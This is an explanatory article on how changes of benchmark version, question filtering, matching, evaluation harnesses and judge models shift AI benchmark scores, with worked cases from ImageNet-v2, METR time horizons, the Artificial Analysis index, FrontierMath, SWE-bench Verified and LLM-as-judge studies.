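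*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that the simulation mixes up real differences in quality between a model's variants with luck. Helping a developer find the best variant is part of a benchmark's job, so only the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is an error. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The best observed rating is then expected to be about 28 points above the family's average, with 14 points from real quality and 14 from luck.

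New votes would remove those 14 points of luck. LMArena points out that it keeps collecting votes after a release. For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it planned to mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed with an earlier reply from the operators because it did not address the incentive to submit dozens of variants and quietly withdraw all but the best.

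New votes on the same site can't remove an advantage that is specific to the site, because it is part of *u*. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena rightly says that ArenaHard, which uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, is not Chatbot Arena. Still, a developer who picks the best of many variants on one benchmark will tend to pick one with a high *u* for that benchmark, and some of its lead will disappear on a different form.

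### How much luck do related models share?

Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions. A favourable set of questions raises all their scores together, so there is less to gain from picking the best variant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that the lead of the best of 27 related variants has to clear the same threshold as the lead of the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how closely the related variants' scores correlate.

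That correlation is easy to get wrong. Among five fine-tuned versions of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, right and wrong answers correlated at about 0.90 over all the questions in two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems). The average of the two benchmark scores, the kind of number a leaderboard ranks by, correlated at only 0.46. This average weights the benchmarks equally, so GSM8K contributes 91% of the chance variation. If 27 variants were equally able, picking the highest scorer would add 0.6 standard errors to its score at a correlation of 0.90, but 1.5 at 0.46.

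But the correlation returns to 0.92 if the random draw is of whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for variants that a company has never released, so Yang and Chen report how many hidden variants a claimed lead could withstand under different assumptions. The first-place claim on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models by their average on six benchmarks, passes an ordinary significance test. But if hidden variants correlate at 0.56 or more, the claim withstands at most eight of them after allowing for the other estimated quantities.

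The lead fails the ordinary test in 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers on the same leaderboard, even before any correction for hidden variants.

### Leaders without private testing

The winner's curse can occur even when developers hide nothing, because the top score on a leaderboard is also the highest of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) randomly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top model's average score over 200 splits of each benchmark differed between the two halves by a mean of 2.38 points across benchmarks. For the models in second to fifth place, the mean differences were between 1.1 and 1.4 points.

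The bias is smaller on a complete benchmark, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Halving it takes about four times as many tasks. To estimate the bias, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of tasks, ranked the models on each sample and compared the top model's score on that sample with its score on the full set. The estimates range from 0.09 points on WildBench's 988 tasks to 3.86 points on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks.

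In early 2026, two of 173 systems shared first place on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Some of those seven records would probably disappear on a new set of similar tasks, though the estimate doesn't make them false.

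The method treats each model's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for luck that varies between runs. It could also be too cautious in correcting for other luck. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the winner's score was on average 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it.

### Questions that current models fail

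Makers of hard benchmarks often discard questions that current models can answer, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Choosing questions based on a model's failures is called *adversarial filtering*. It selects questions the model can't solve, along with questions it could solve but got wrong by chance.

Suppose a model solves 200 of 1,000 questions half the time and never solves the other 800, so its expected score is 10%. The benchmark's makers run it once and keep the questions it failed, which are the 800 and about 100 of the 200. Its recorded score on these 900 questions is zero because the makers kept only its failures. On a second run, the unchanged model solves about 50 of them, or 5.6%.

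The model shows a false gain of 5.6 points if its starting score is taken as zero. Compared with its score on the original 1,000 questions, it shows a false decline of 4.4 points, because the filter removed half of the questions it could sometimes solve.

A second model might also score 10% but solve each of a different 200 questions half the time. The filter would keep all 200 because the first model never solves them.

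| Runs of the first model, all of which it must fail | Questions kept | First model's next score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 900 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 850 | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 825 | 1.5% | 12.1% |

More runs reduce the first model's false gain on its next attempt, but they increase the second model's false lead. If the second model came out after the benchmark, it would look like a large improvement on the first. The lead disappears if both models can solve the same 200 questions. Real pairs of models probably fall between these two cases, and closely related models probably show a smaller false lead.

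Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and a model never matches those keys but solves 70% of the other 950 questions. It fails 285 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys, so keeping only the questions it fails raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to 15%. Wrong keys reduce the slope, as the previous section explained, so a filter meant to separate strong models better can partly undo that improvement unless experts check the remaining questions.

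Software testers can make the same error without publishing a benchmark. *Regression Effects*, a section of Cohen's (1995) textbook on experimental methods for AI, describes a Dr. X who runs a program on 100 problems, modifies it and then tests the new version only on the ten problems with the lowest scores. The scores go up, but they would probably have gone up without the modification. If a problem's first score was the lowest possible, chance can only raise it, and other very low scores are likely to include some bad luck.

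Cohen recommends using the same problems before and after. If Dr. X can test the program on only ten, he should rank all 100 by their first score and take every tenth. Another option is to use a control group. *A New View of Statistics*, a guide for sports scientists, recommends this over correcting the change scores with a formula. For Dr. X, the control would be the unmodified program, run again on the same ten problems.

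### Matching on a noisy measure

Matching new questions to old ones to avoid these problems can itself introduce regression to the mean when the two sets of questions come from different populations.

Wainer (2000) explains the reason with two groups of people, one of which scores higher on average. If someone's score is midway between the two group means, their true score is probably lower than that if they belong to the weaker group, and higher if they belong to the stronger group. Kelley's equation estimates the true score as the group's mean plus the reliability times the difference between the observed score and that mean.

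Consider two groups of models with mean scores of 40 and 60 on a test whose reliability is 0.8 in each group. A model that scores 50 has an estimated true score of 48 if it comes from the weaker group and 52 if it comes from the stronger. If a set of models from each group is matched at a score of 50, the two sets will differ by about four points on an equivalent form, even though the models haven't changed.

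Thorndike (1942), in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment*, showed that groups matched in this way will differ systematically on other measures. The size and direction of the difference depend on how far apart the parent populations are and how closely the matching measure correlates with the other measure. He proposed matching on predicted true scores, which in the example means pairing models that score 52.5 in the weaker group with models that score 47.5 in the stronger. Kahneman (1965) complained that psychologists had largely ignored the warning and still matched on observed scores. The same mechanism later affected one of the best-known replications in machine learning.

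### The case of ImageNet-v2

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used to test image recognition since around 2010. Its makers gathered images from search engines and asked annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select the ones that showed the object on their label. They kept the images that a convincing majority selected. The share of annotators who select an image is its *selection frequency*, which roughly indicates how easy the image is to recognise.

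In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to see whether progress on the original ImageNet test set was genuine. They collected candidate images from Flickr and had about ten annotators judge whether each one showed a given class of object. Annotators did the same for a sample of the original images. The share of annotators who said an image showed the class was its selection frequency. For each class, Recht and colleagues then picked ten new images that matched the distribution of selection frequencies in the original images. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range.

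The matching seemed to have worked, as the average selection frequency was 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. Yet models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. Models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, which gave little support to the explanation that years of work on one test set had produced models that recognised little beyond it.

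Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching. With ten annotators, an image's observed selection frequency is an unbiased but noisy estimate of its true value. The Flickr candidates were largely unsorted and included many poor images, whereas the ImageNet images had already passed a quality check. So, as with Wainer's two groups, an observed frequency of 75% was more likely to be an overestimate for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image.

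Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show that the bias shrinks as the number of annotators grows. In one case they plot, true selection frequencies average 50% among the candidates and 60% among the old images. With *n* annotators, a share *n*/(*n* + 4) of the matched set has the distribution of the old images, and the rest has the distribution of the candidates. The matched set therefore averages 57% with 10 annotators and 59% with 40, and it reaches 60% only as *n* goes to infinity.

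The original annotations could not reveal this. Engstrom and colleagues compare the situation to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. After ten flips of each coin, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time, and only new flips can tell them apart from the rigged ones.

Repeating the measurement for images requires new annotators. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 people, in grids that mixed old and new images so that the annotators couldn't tell which was which. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-v2, so the new set was 4.5 points lower, where it had previously been two points higher. Both averages were far higher than in 2019, probably because only annotators with a good record could take part.

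That change of procedure might cast doubt on the comparison, so they also reanalyzed the 2019 data. When they matched with five annotators per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as it should if the explanation is right. They also matched using only some of the annotations, and those gave average selection frequencies 2 to 3 points higher than the annotations they had held back.

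The last step was to estimate how accurate the models would have been on ImageNet-v2 if its images had matched the original ones in true selection frequency. The original drop averaged 11.7 points across the tested models. Reweighting the images by the new selection frequencies reduced it to 5.7 points, which is still too high because frequencies measured with 40 annotators are still somewhat noisy. The jackknife, a standard correction for bias in small samples, brought it to 4.6. A model that explicitly accounted for the annotators' noise gave 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. The three estimates rest on different assumptions, but even the crudest, 5.7 points, is only about half the original drop.

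The correction also changed the slope. In the original results, a gain of one point on ImageNet came with a gain of about 1.13 points on ImageNet-v2, which researchers had taken as evidence that models were not overfitted to the old images. After the correction, the figure was 1.01 ± 0.09, no longer clearly different from one. This weakens one argument against overfitting, but doesn't show that overfitting occurred.

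Engstrom and colleagues could not say what caused the remaining 3.6 points. Annotators differ in how readily they select images, which adds noise that the correction does not account for. Judging standards may also have changed over the years. If so, the old images had passed both the old and the new standard, but the new images had passed only the new one. Overfitting and real differences between the photographs are also possible causes.

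Some images have more than one correct label. A photograph of a desk may also show a monitor, but a model that answers "monitor" gets no credit if the answer key says "desk". In *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) later had people check all 10,000 ImageNet-v2 images against labels suggested by a model. They found that 47.88% of the images had two or more valid labels, and that models were less accurate on images with more labels.

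This percentage alone can't explain a drop between the versions, because ImageNet has such images too. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 1,000 images from both sets, in which the share was 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-v2. If models were 20 points less accurate on such images, the 4.4-point difference would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.9 points. Multiple labels could therefore account for part of the remaining 3.6 points, but hardly for the whole original drop. Their effect may also partly overlap with that of selection frequency, since annotators may hesitate over an image when its label names only one of several objects.

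## How much have version changes moved the results of AI benchmarks?

When the same models have scores on both versions of a benchmark, the version change works as a natural experiment. The models haven't improved, so the term for real change drops out of the three-part equation, and any difference comes from easiness, slope, luck or *u*. The experiment is seldom clean, because maintainers tend to replace a version when the strongest models have nearly solved it, and they often change the questions, weights and software together. Most of the cases below therefore show the size of the total form effect but don't isolate unequal loading.

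### METR's two time horizons

METR, a research organisation that measures the autonomous abilities of AI models, reports results as *time horizons*. It first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task and *β* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

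In January 2026, METR replaced Time Horizon 1, the original version of its benchmark, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the description or estimated length of 53 others. The total rose from 170 to 228, of which 102 are unchanged. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR has measured human times for five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

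METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon on the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The announcement gives the old and new estimates, in minutes, for seven models.

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
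| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The horizons of the two weakest models fell on the new version, while the other five rose. A version that was only harder or easier would have moved all seven in the same direction, but the equation predicts this mixed pattern if the new version has a steeper slope. A straight line fitted to the seven pairs on a logarithmic scale gives 1.26 doublings on the new version for each doubling on the old one. Without the two GPT-4 models, both from 2023, the figure is 1.03, so nearly all the evidence for a steeper slope comes from those two models.

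Chance could account for many of the individual changes. GPT-5's new value of 214 minutes is well inside its old confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The November GPT-4 is the only model whose new value, 3.6 minutes, falls outside its old interval, 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

### Separating the tasks from the software

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both kinds of software, so the two changes can be examined separately. The horizons are again in minutes.

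| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changes. The new tasks raise o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect, so their effect seems to depend on the software, though the difference could be due to chance. On the old tasks, changing only the software shortens GPT-4o's horizon by a third.

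METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the software. The March 2023 GPT-4 result supports this, because METR apparently ran that model on the new tasks with the old software before OpenAI withdrew it. If so, Inspect can't have caused its 35% drop. But in paired comparisons across the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, while the other three models tested showed no significant difference. METR takes this as evidence that these two models are somewhat sensitive to the prompts and tools around them. In the notation of the first section, their *u* is higher under Vivaria.

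A model's time horizon can change a lot even when its average task score shows no statistically significant change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three models with no significant difference in score, but its horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 minutes under Inspect.

One reason is that few tasks lie near any given model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique written before the new version came out, counts only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests.

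In the discussion below the critique, one commenter notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 75% on the tasks overall and GPT-5 scores 70%, yet this five-point gap becomes a twofold difference in horizon. A METR employee, speaking for himself, replies that horizons grow exponentially whichever reasonable curve METR fits, because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and average scores have risen roughly in a straight line. His argument supports the exponential shape of the trend, but the steepness can still change with the list of tasks.

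### Did progress turn out to be faster?

METR summarises the trend as a doubling time, the number of days in which the frontier's time horizon doubles.

| Models released | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new version, because METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns. In the second row, the doubling time is a fifth shorter with the new version, so annual growth since 2023 rises from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

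Some commentators took the release as confirmation that AI progress had sped up. Each column of the table supports this, since the doubling time since 2024 is much shorter than the doubling time since 2023 on either version. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also rose faster from about April 2024. Differences across a row, however, reflect the change of version, because both columns describe the same period and mostly the same models. Comparing the familiar doubling time of seven months with the new one of 89 days makes progress look 2.2 times as fast. On the old version alone, the later period is 1.8 times as fast as the whole, and the change of version supplies the remaining factor of 1.2.

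Comparing two models shows the form effect in the trend. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is 54 times that of the March 2023 GPT-4 on the old version and 91 times on the new one. The models are therefore 5.7 doublings apart on the old version and 6.5 on the new one, over the same period. This difference alone would shorten the doubling time by 12%. The rest of the reduction has to come from the models in between and from METR fitting the two trends to different sets of models.

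METR is cautious about the shorter doubling time. It believes that the new tasks differ slightly in their distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them, and that the new trend therefore measures something slightly different. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old version's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR points out that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two versions share many. Their estimates should therefore be closer than the interval suggests, so falling just inside it is only weak evidence that the versions agree.

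### A correction without new tasks or new runs

In March 2026, METR published a note on its modelling assumptions after finding a mistake in the curve fitting. The software had added a penalty for steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones. The March 3 correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models.

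All the doubling times in the table above predate the correction. The note doesn't include revised figures, but an error that pushes the two ends of a trend apart makes growth look faster, so the corrected doubling times should be somewhat longer. The models' answers were the same before and after the correction, so this is an unusually clear example of a form effect caused by scoring alone.

The note also describes an experiment that changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from about 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better. Removing the occasional failures on very easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time, almost doubled to more than two hours.

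The choice of tasks matters as much. If METR counts only its private tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' change by 5% to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from a few public research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0% to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at tasks of this kind. If so, its advantage is real but would look smaller on a benchmark version with fewer such tasks.

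By the note's estimate, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Because of regression toward the mean, the tasks that METR lists as longest are likely to be shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of models that solve them. Correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but the author warns against relying on that range because the method extrapolates from data with added noise to data with none.

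METR considers the selection of tasks the most important of these uncertainties, often a factor of two in either direction. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The page keeps results from the old and new versions as separate series, so readers can avoid combining them into one trend.

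### Where GPT-6 Astra's new lead came from

The Artificial Analysis index changed more often. Its version history lists four new versions in September 2026. Artificial Analysis had held back updates to keep the index stable while several companies launched major models, then released version 4.2 the day after GPT-6 Astra launched.

As described in the first section, Astra's score fell from 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the index to 53 on version 4.3. Over the same versions, its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3. All three leads date from the week of September 3 to 9, so new versions of the index changed the result from a tie to a clear improvement within days.

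Because the index is a weighted average, we can trace the lead to its components. Artificial Analysis (2026) published most of the differences between the two models on version 4.3, and multiplying each difference by the component's weight gives that component's contribution to the lead.

| Component | Astra's lead over Sol | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucinations (AA-Omniscience) | 41 points | 5% | 2.1 |
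| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 points | 10% | 1.9 |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | about 90 Elo | 15% | 0.7 |
| Office workflows (AutomationBench-AA) | 9 points | 5% | 0.4 |
| Factual accuracy (AA-Omniscience) | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |
| Long documents (GDP.pdf) | 4 points | 10% | 0.4 |

Elo is a rating computed from pairwise comparisons. The table counts 20 Elo as one point, as in the index's current methodology. The six contributions add up to 5.9 points, almost the whole lead, so the other five components must roughly cancel out. Sol leads by about 45 Elo on one of those five, a set of occupational tasks called GDPval-AA.

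Most of the growth in Astra's lead over Sol comes from replacing and reweighting tests other than AA-Omniscience, not from Astra's much lower hallucination rate, which AA-Omniscience already measured in the older version. With that version's weights of 8% for accuracy and 4% for avoiding hallucinations, AA-Omniscience would have put Astra 2.0 points ahead. Astra's total lead was only 0.3 points, so it must have been about 1.7 points behind on the other tests. On version 4.3, Astra is about 3.5 points ahead on the other tests.

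As the second section explained, a change in easiness or loading can't account for Astra's rise. The most likely explanation is *u*, meaning that Astra has strengths that help on the new tests but didn't help on the old ones. The scores can't show whether those strengths are part of the ability the index is supposed to measure, because that depends on how one defines intelligence.

GDP.pdf, one of the new tests, changed again within the same week. On version 4.2, Astra scored 33.2% and Sol 28.2%. After version 4.3 improved the handling of oversized images, they scored 31% and 27%. Each score is an average over 500 attempts, so chance could explain drops of this size. Without a rerun on the old settings, the effect of the new image handling on the scores is unknown.

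### Corrected problems

A new version can also correct errors in the old one. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, published a corrected second version in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, now has 43 problems instead of 50. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026.

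These two scores come from different models on different versions, so the difference between them reflects both progress and the correction. A rough calculation suggests that the correction contributed little. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and every fault caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. If the faults affected the best model of 2025 in the same proportion, its 5% would have been about 9% on a set without faults. The correction would then explain about four points of a rise of more than 90, unless Epoch AI also happened to remove the hardest problems.

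Like the wrong answer keys in the second section, such faults also lower the slope, so the same progress would have produced a smaller gain on the old version than on the corrected one.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks from the previous section, has similar faults but no corrected set of scores to compare. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct solutions might therefore score no more than 84%. The shared record in early 2026 was 79.2%, which leaves little room for improvement.

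The 59.4% doesn't apply to the remaining 362 tasks, because OpenAI selected tasks that models often fail, which raises the share of faulty ones, as the previous section showed. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. Memorised solutions raise a model's score and faulty tests lower it, so a new version that fixed both problems could move the score in either direction. Two models with equal scores today could then get very different ones.

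### One model with two harnesses

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles without instructions, can change even when the puzzles stay the same. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard *harness*, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

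The 37-point gap is more than four times Astra's drop on the Artificial Analysis index. None of it can be progress, since the model and the date were the same. The foundation uses the lower score for comparisons with other companies' models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them.

Astra's 99.9% is arguably the more realistic score, because customers buy the model together with such features. Measuring it this way is reasonable as long as other models also run with their makers' best software. Comparing the 99.9% with an older model's score on the standard harness creates a false gain.

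Testing a single model on two forms shows only the total form effect at that model's level of ability. The new harness may make the puzzles easier for all models, help strong models more than weak ones, or suit OpenAI's models in particular. Telling these apart would require testing several models, including some from other companies, with both harnesses.

### When only the judge changes

Maintainers also replace the language models that grade answers. When Artificial Analysis changed the graders for its index in August 2026, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same update introduced a new version of a customer-service test, so these changes can't be attributed to the new graders alone.

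In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) changed only the model acting as judge. Older and newer versions of three open models scored the same 348 research proposals under the same instructions. The proposals were based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already rated the soundness of the ideas. Zhang and Yang registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting each stage of the data.

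They set aside 48 proposals, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, as anchors for checking and calibrating the judges. The rest formed the pool. The table shows how far the pool's mean score shifted, in standard deviations, and what share of the top 30% of proposals changed when the judge changed. The last column shows the gap between sound and flawed anchors, also in standard deviations.

| Old and new judge | Shift in the mean | Change in the top 30% | Gap between sound and flawed |
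|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 → 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 1.00 → 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 → 0.24 |

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter and found that two of the three judges became more lenient. The confidence interval for Gemma's shift includes zero.

The changes in the top 30% are partly noise, since a judge that scores the same proposals twice will select somewhat different ones. Zhang and Yang measured this noise with a second run and found that the new version produced more turnover than a rerun did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral would have occurred without a new version, whereas nearly all of Gemma's came from the version change.

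Mistral's new version, used as a judge, gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. But it could no longer turn its assessment into a useful score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same judge distinguished good from bad normally on a set of code reviews. Because its scores on the proposals barely varied with quality, their mean is weak evidence of whether the judge is lenient or strict.

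Gemma comes closest to demonstrating unequal slopes. Zhang and Yang divided the pool of proposals into thirds by the human reviewers' overall scores. The new Gemma scored the weakest third 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, the middle third 0.20 higher and the strongest third 0.43 higher, while the average hardly changed. Because the thirds are based on human scores rather than either judge's, selection on a judge's chance errors can't have produced this pattern. The gap between sound and flawed anchors is also much wider under the new judge, which suggests that it has a higher loading. However, the human scores are an imperfect measure of quality, and there are only 24 sound and flawed anchors in total.

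An obvious repair is to convert the old judge's scores to the new judge's scale. Zhang and Yang tried a straight-line conversion,

new score = *γ* × old score + *δ*

where *δ* corrects a general shift in strictness and *γ* stretches or compresses the scale. With *γ* and *δ* fitted on 24 anchors, it failed for both Qwen and Gemma. Part of the problem with Gemma was that the old judge had squeezed the anchors into a range of two points, too narrow for a reliable estimate of *γ*.

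Fitting the conversion on random samples from the pool worked better for Qwen. With 40 or more proposals, it typically removed about 80% of the shift in the mean. For Gemma, even 80 proposals were usually too few to remove two-thirds of the shift, though a shift close to zero leaves little to remove. For both judges, a line fitted on the entire pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals' scores moved.

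Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new judge gives one a 5 and the other an 8. Any formula that uses only the old score has to assign both proposals the same new score, so it can get their average of 6.5 right but can't recover the difference between them. Some of that difference may be chance. For Gemma, however, the changes in individual scores were largely repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81 between two halves of the data where Zhang and Yang could measure them reliably. The new judge must be responding to something in the proposals that the old scores don't reflect.

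Giving both judges the same additional facts about each proposal didn't make them agree more either. Zhang and Yang's data rule out an effect of 0.14 standard deviations or more, so the disagreement seems to come almost entirely from how the judges assess a proposal rather than from what they know about it.

Recalibration can still help when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. In a later test, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool, and the two models' scores put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. A calibration that preserved the order of the scores reduced this to 19%. It could not change which proposals were in the top 30%, because that depends only on their order.

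## When are two versions parallel, and how can that be checked?

A maintainer can prevent many of these shifts by making a new version that behaves like the old one. Psychometrics precisely defines degrees of similarity between test forms, and the less similar two forms are, the more false changes are possible.

### Degrees of likeness

Two forms are *strictly parallel* if every test taker has the same true score on both and random error has the same variance on both. The easiness and slope terms of the three-part equation are then zero, so a model's score can differ between the forms only by chance or because the model has changed. Standardised scores can also be compared fairly, because the loadings are equal.

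Forms with equal true scores but unequal error are called *tau-equivalent*, after the Greek letter for the true score. Their easiness and slope terms are still zero, so only standardised scores can be misleading, as in the second section's example of unequal noise.

The weakest likeness is a linear relation between the true scores, and such forms are *congeneric*. The second section's first example is a pair of this kind, with easiness 40 and slope 4 on form A, and 25 and 6 on form B. Their true scores follow

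*T_B* = 1.5 *T_A* − 35

Both terms remain here, but the same formula converts every model's true score, so anyone who knows the formula can remove them. Standardised scores are comparable only if the two forms also have the same reliability.

True scores include *u*. If a model has an advantage on one form that it lacks on the other, as Astra apparently does on the newer index, no straight line connects the true scores on the two forms, so none of the three definitions applies. Two forms can also be strictly parallel and still measure the ability badly, if the same irrelevant trick raises scores on both.

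### Rigorously and nominally parallel forms

Lord (1964), in *Nominally and Rigorously Parallel Test Forms*, observed that test forms used interchangeably are never rigorously parallel in practice, only nominally so, however much effort goes into them. He showed that such forms still have a standard error of measurement, but it differs from the one in classical test theory.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and can solve 60% of a large pool. If it takes one form of 100 questions repeatedly, its score never changes, so the classical standard error is zero. Its scores on different random forms of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and the difference between its scores on two such forms has a standard deviation of 6.9. Some forms happen to contain easier questions, which affects all models alike, and this part of the variation cancels out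 when two models are compared on the same form.

Rewording a question can by itself change whether a model answers it correctly. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same questions in seven equivalent wordings, running each wording several times. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, when Qwen-3 8B answered a question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time if it changed. Rewording caused more disagreement than rerunning in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Error bars based only on reruns are therefore too narrow for comparing versions.

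### Making both forms at once

The safest way to get parallel forms is to make both before releasing either. The makers write one large pool of questions, try it on a group of models, and estimate each question's difficulty and slope. They then put questions with similar values into small groups, or strata, and divide each stratum between the forms at random.

Suppose models' success rates across the 400 questions in a pool have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the makers split the pool in half at random, the difference in average success rate between the halves has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If they first pair questions whose success rates differ by five points and toss a coin for each pair, that standard deviation falls to about 0.4 points. The coin tosses also balance unmeasured factors on average, such as who wrote a question. Errors in the difficulty estimates don't favour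 either half, because both come from the same pool.

A test written later to imitate an old one lacks this protection. New writers produce a different population of questions, so matching on noisy estimates can introduce the bias that affected ImageNet-v2. The old questions may also have leaked into training data in the meantime, which a random split cannot undo.

### Means, variances and outside correlations

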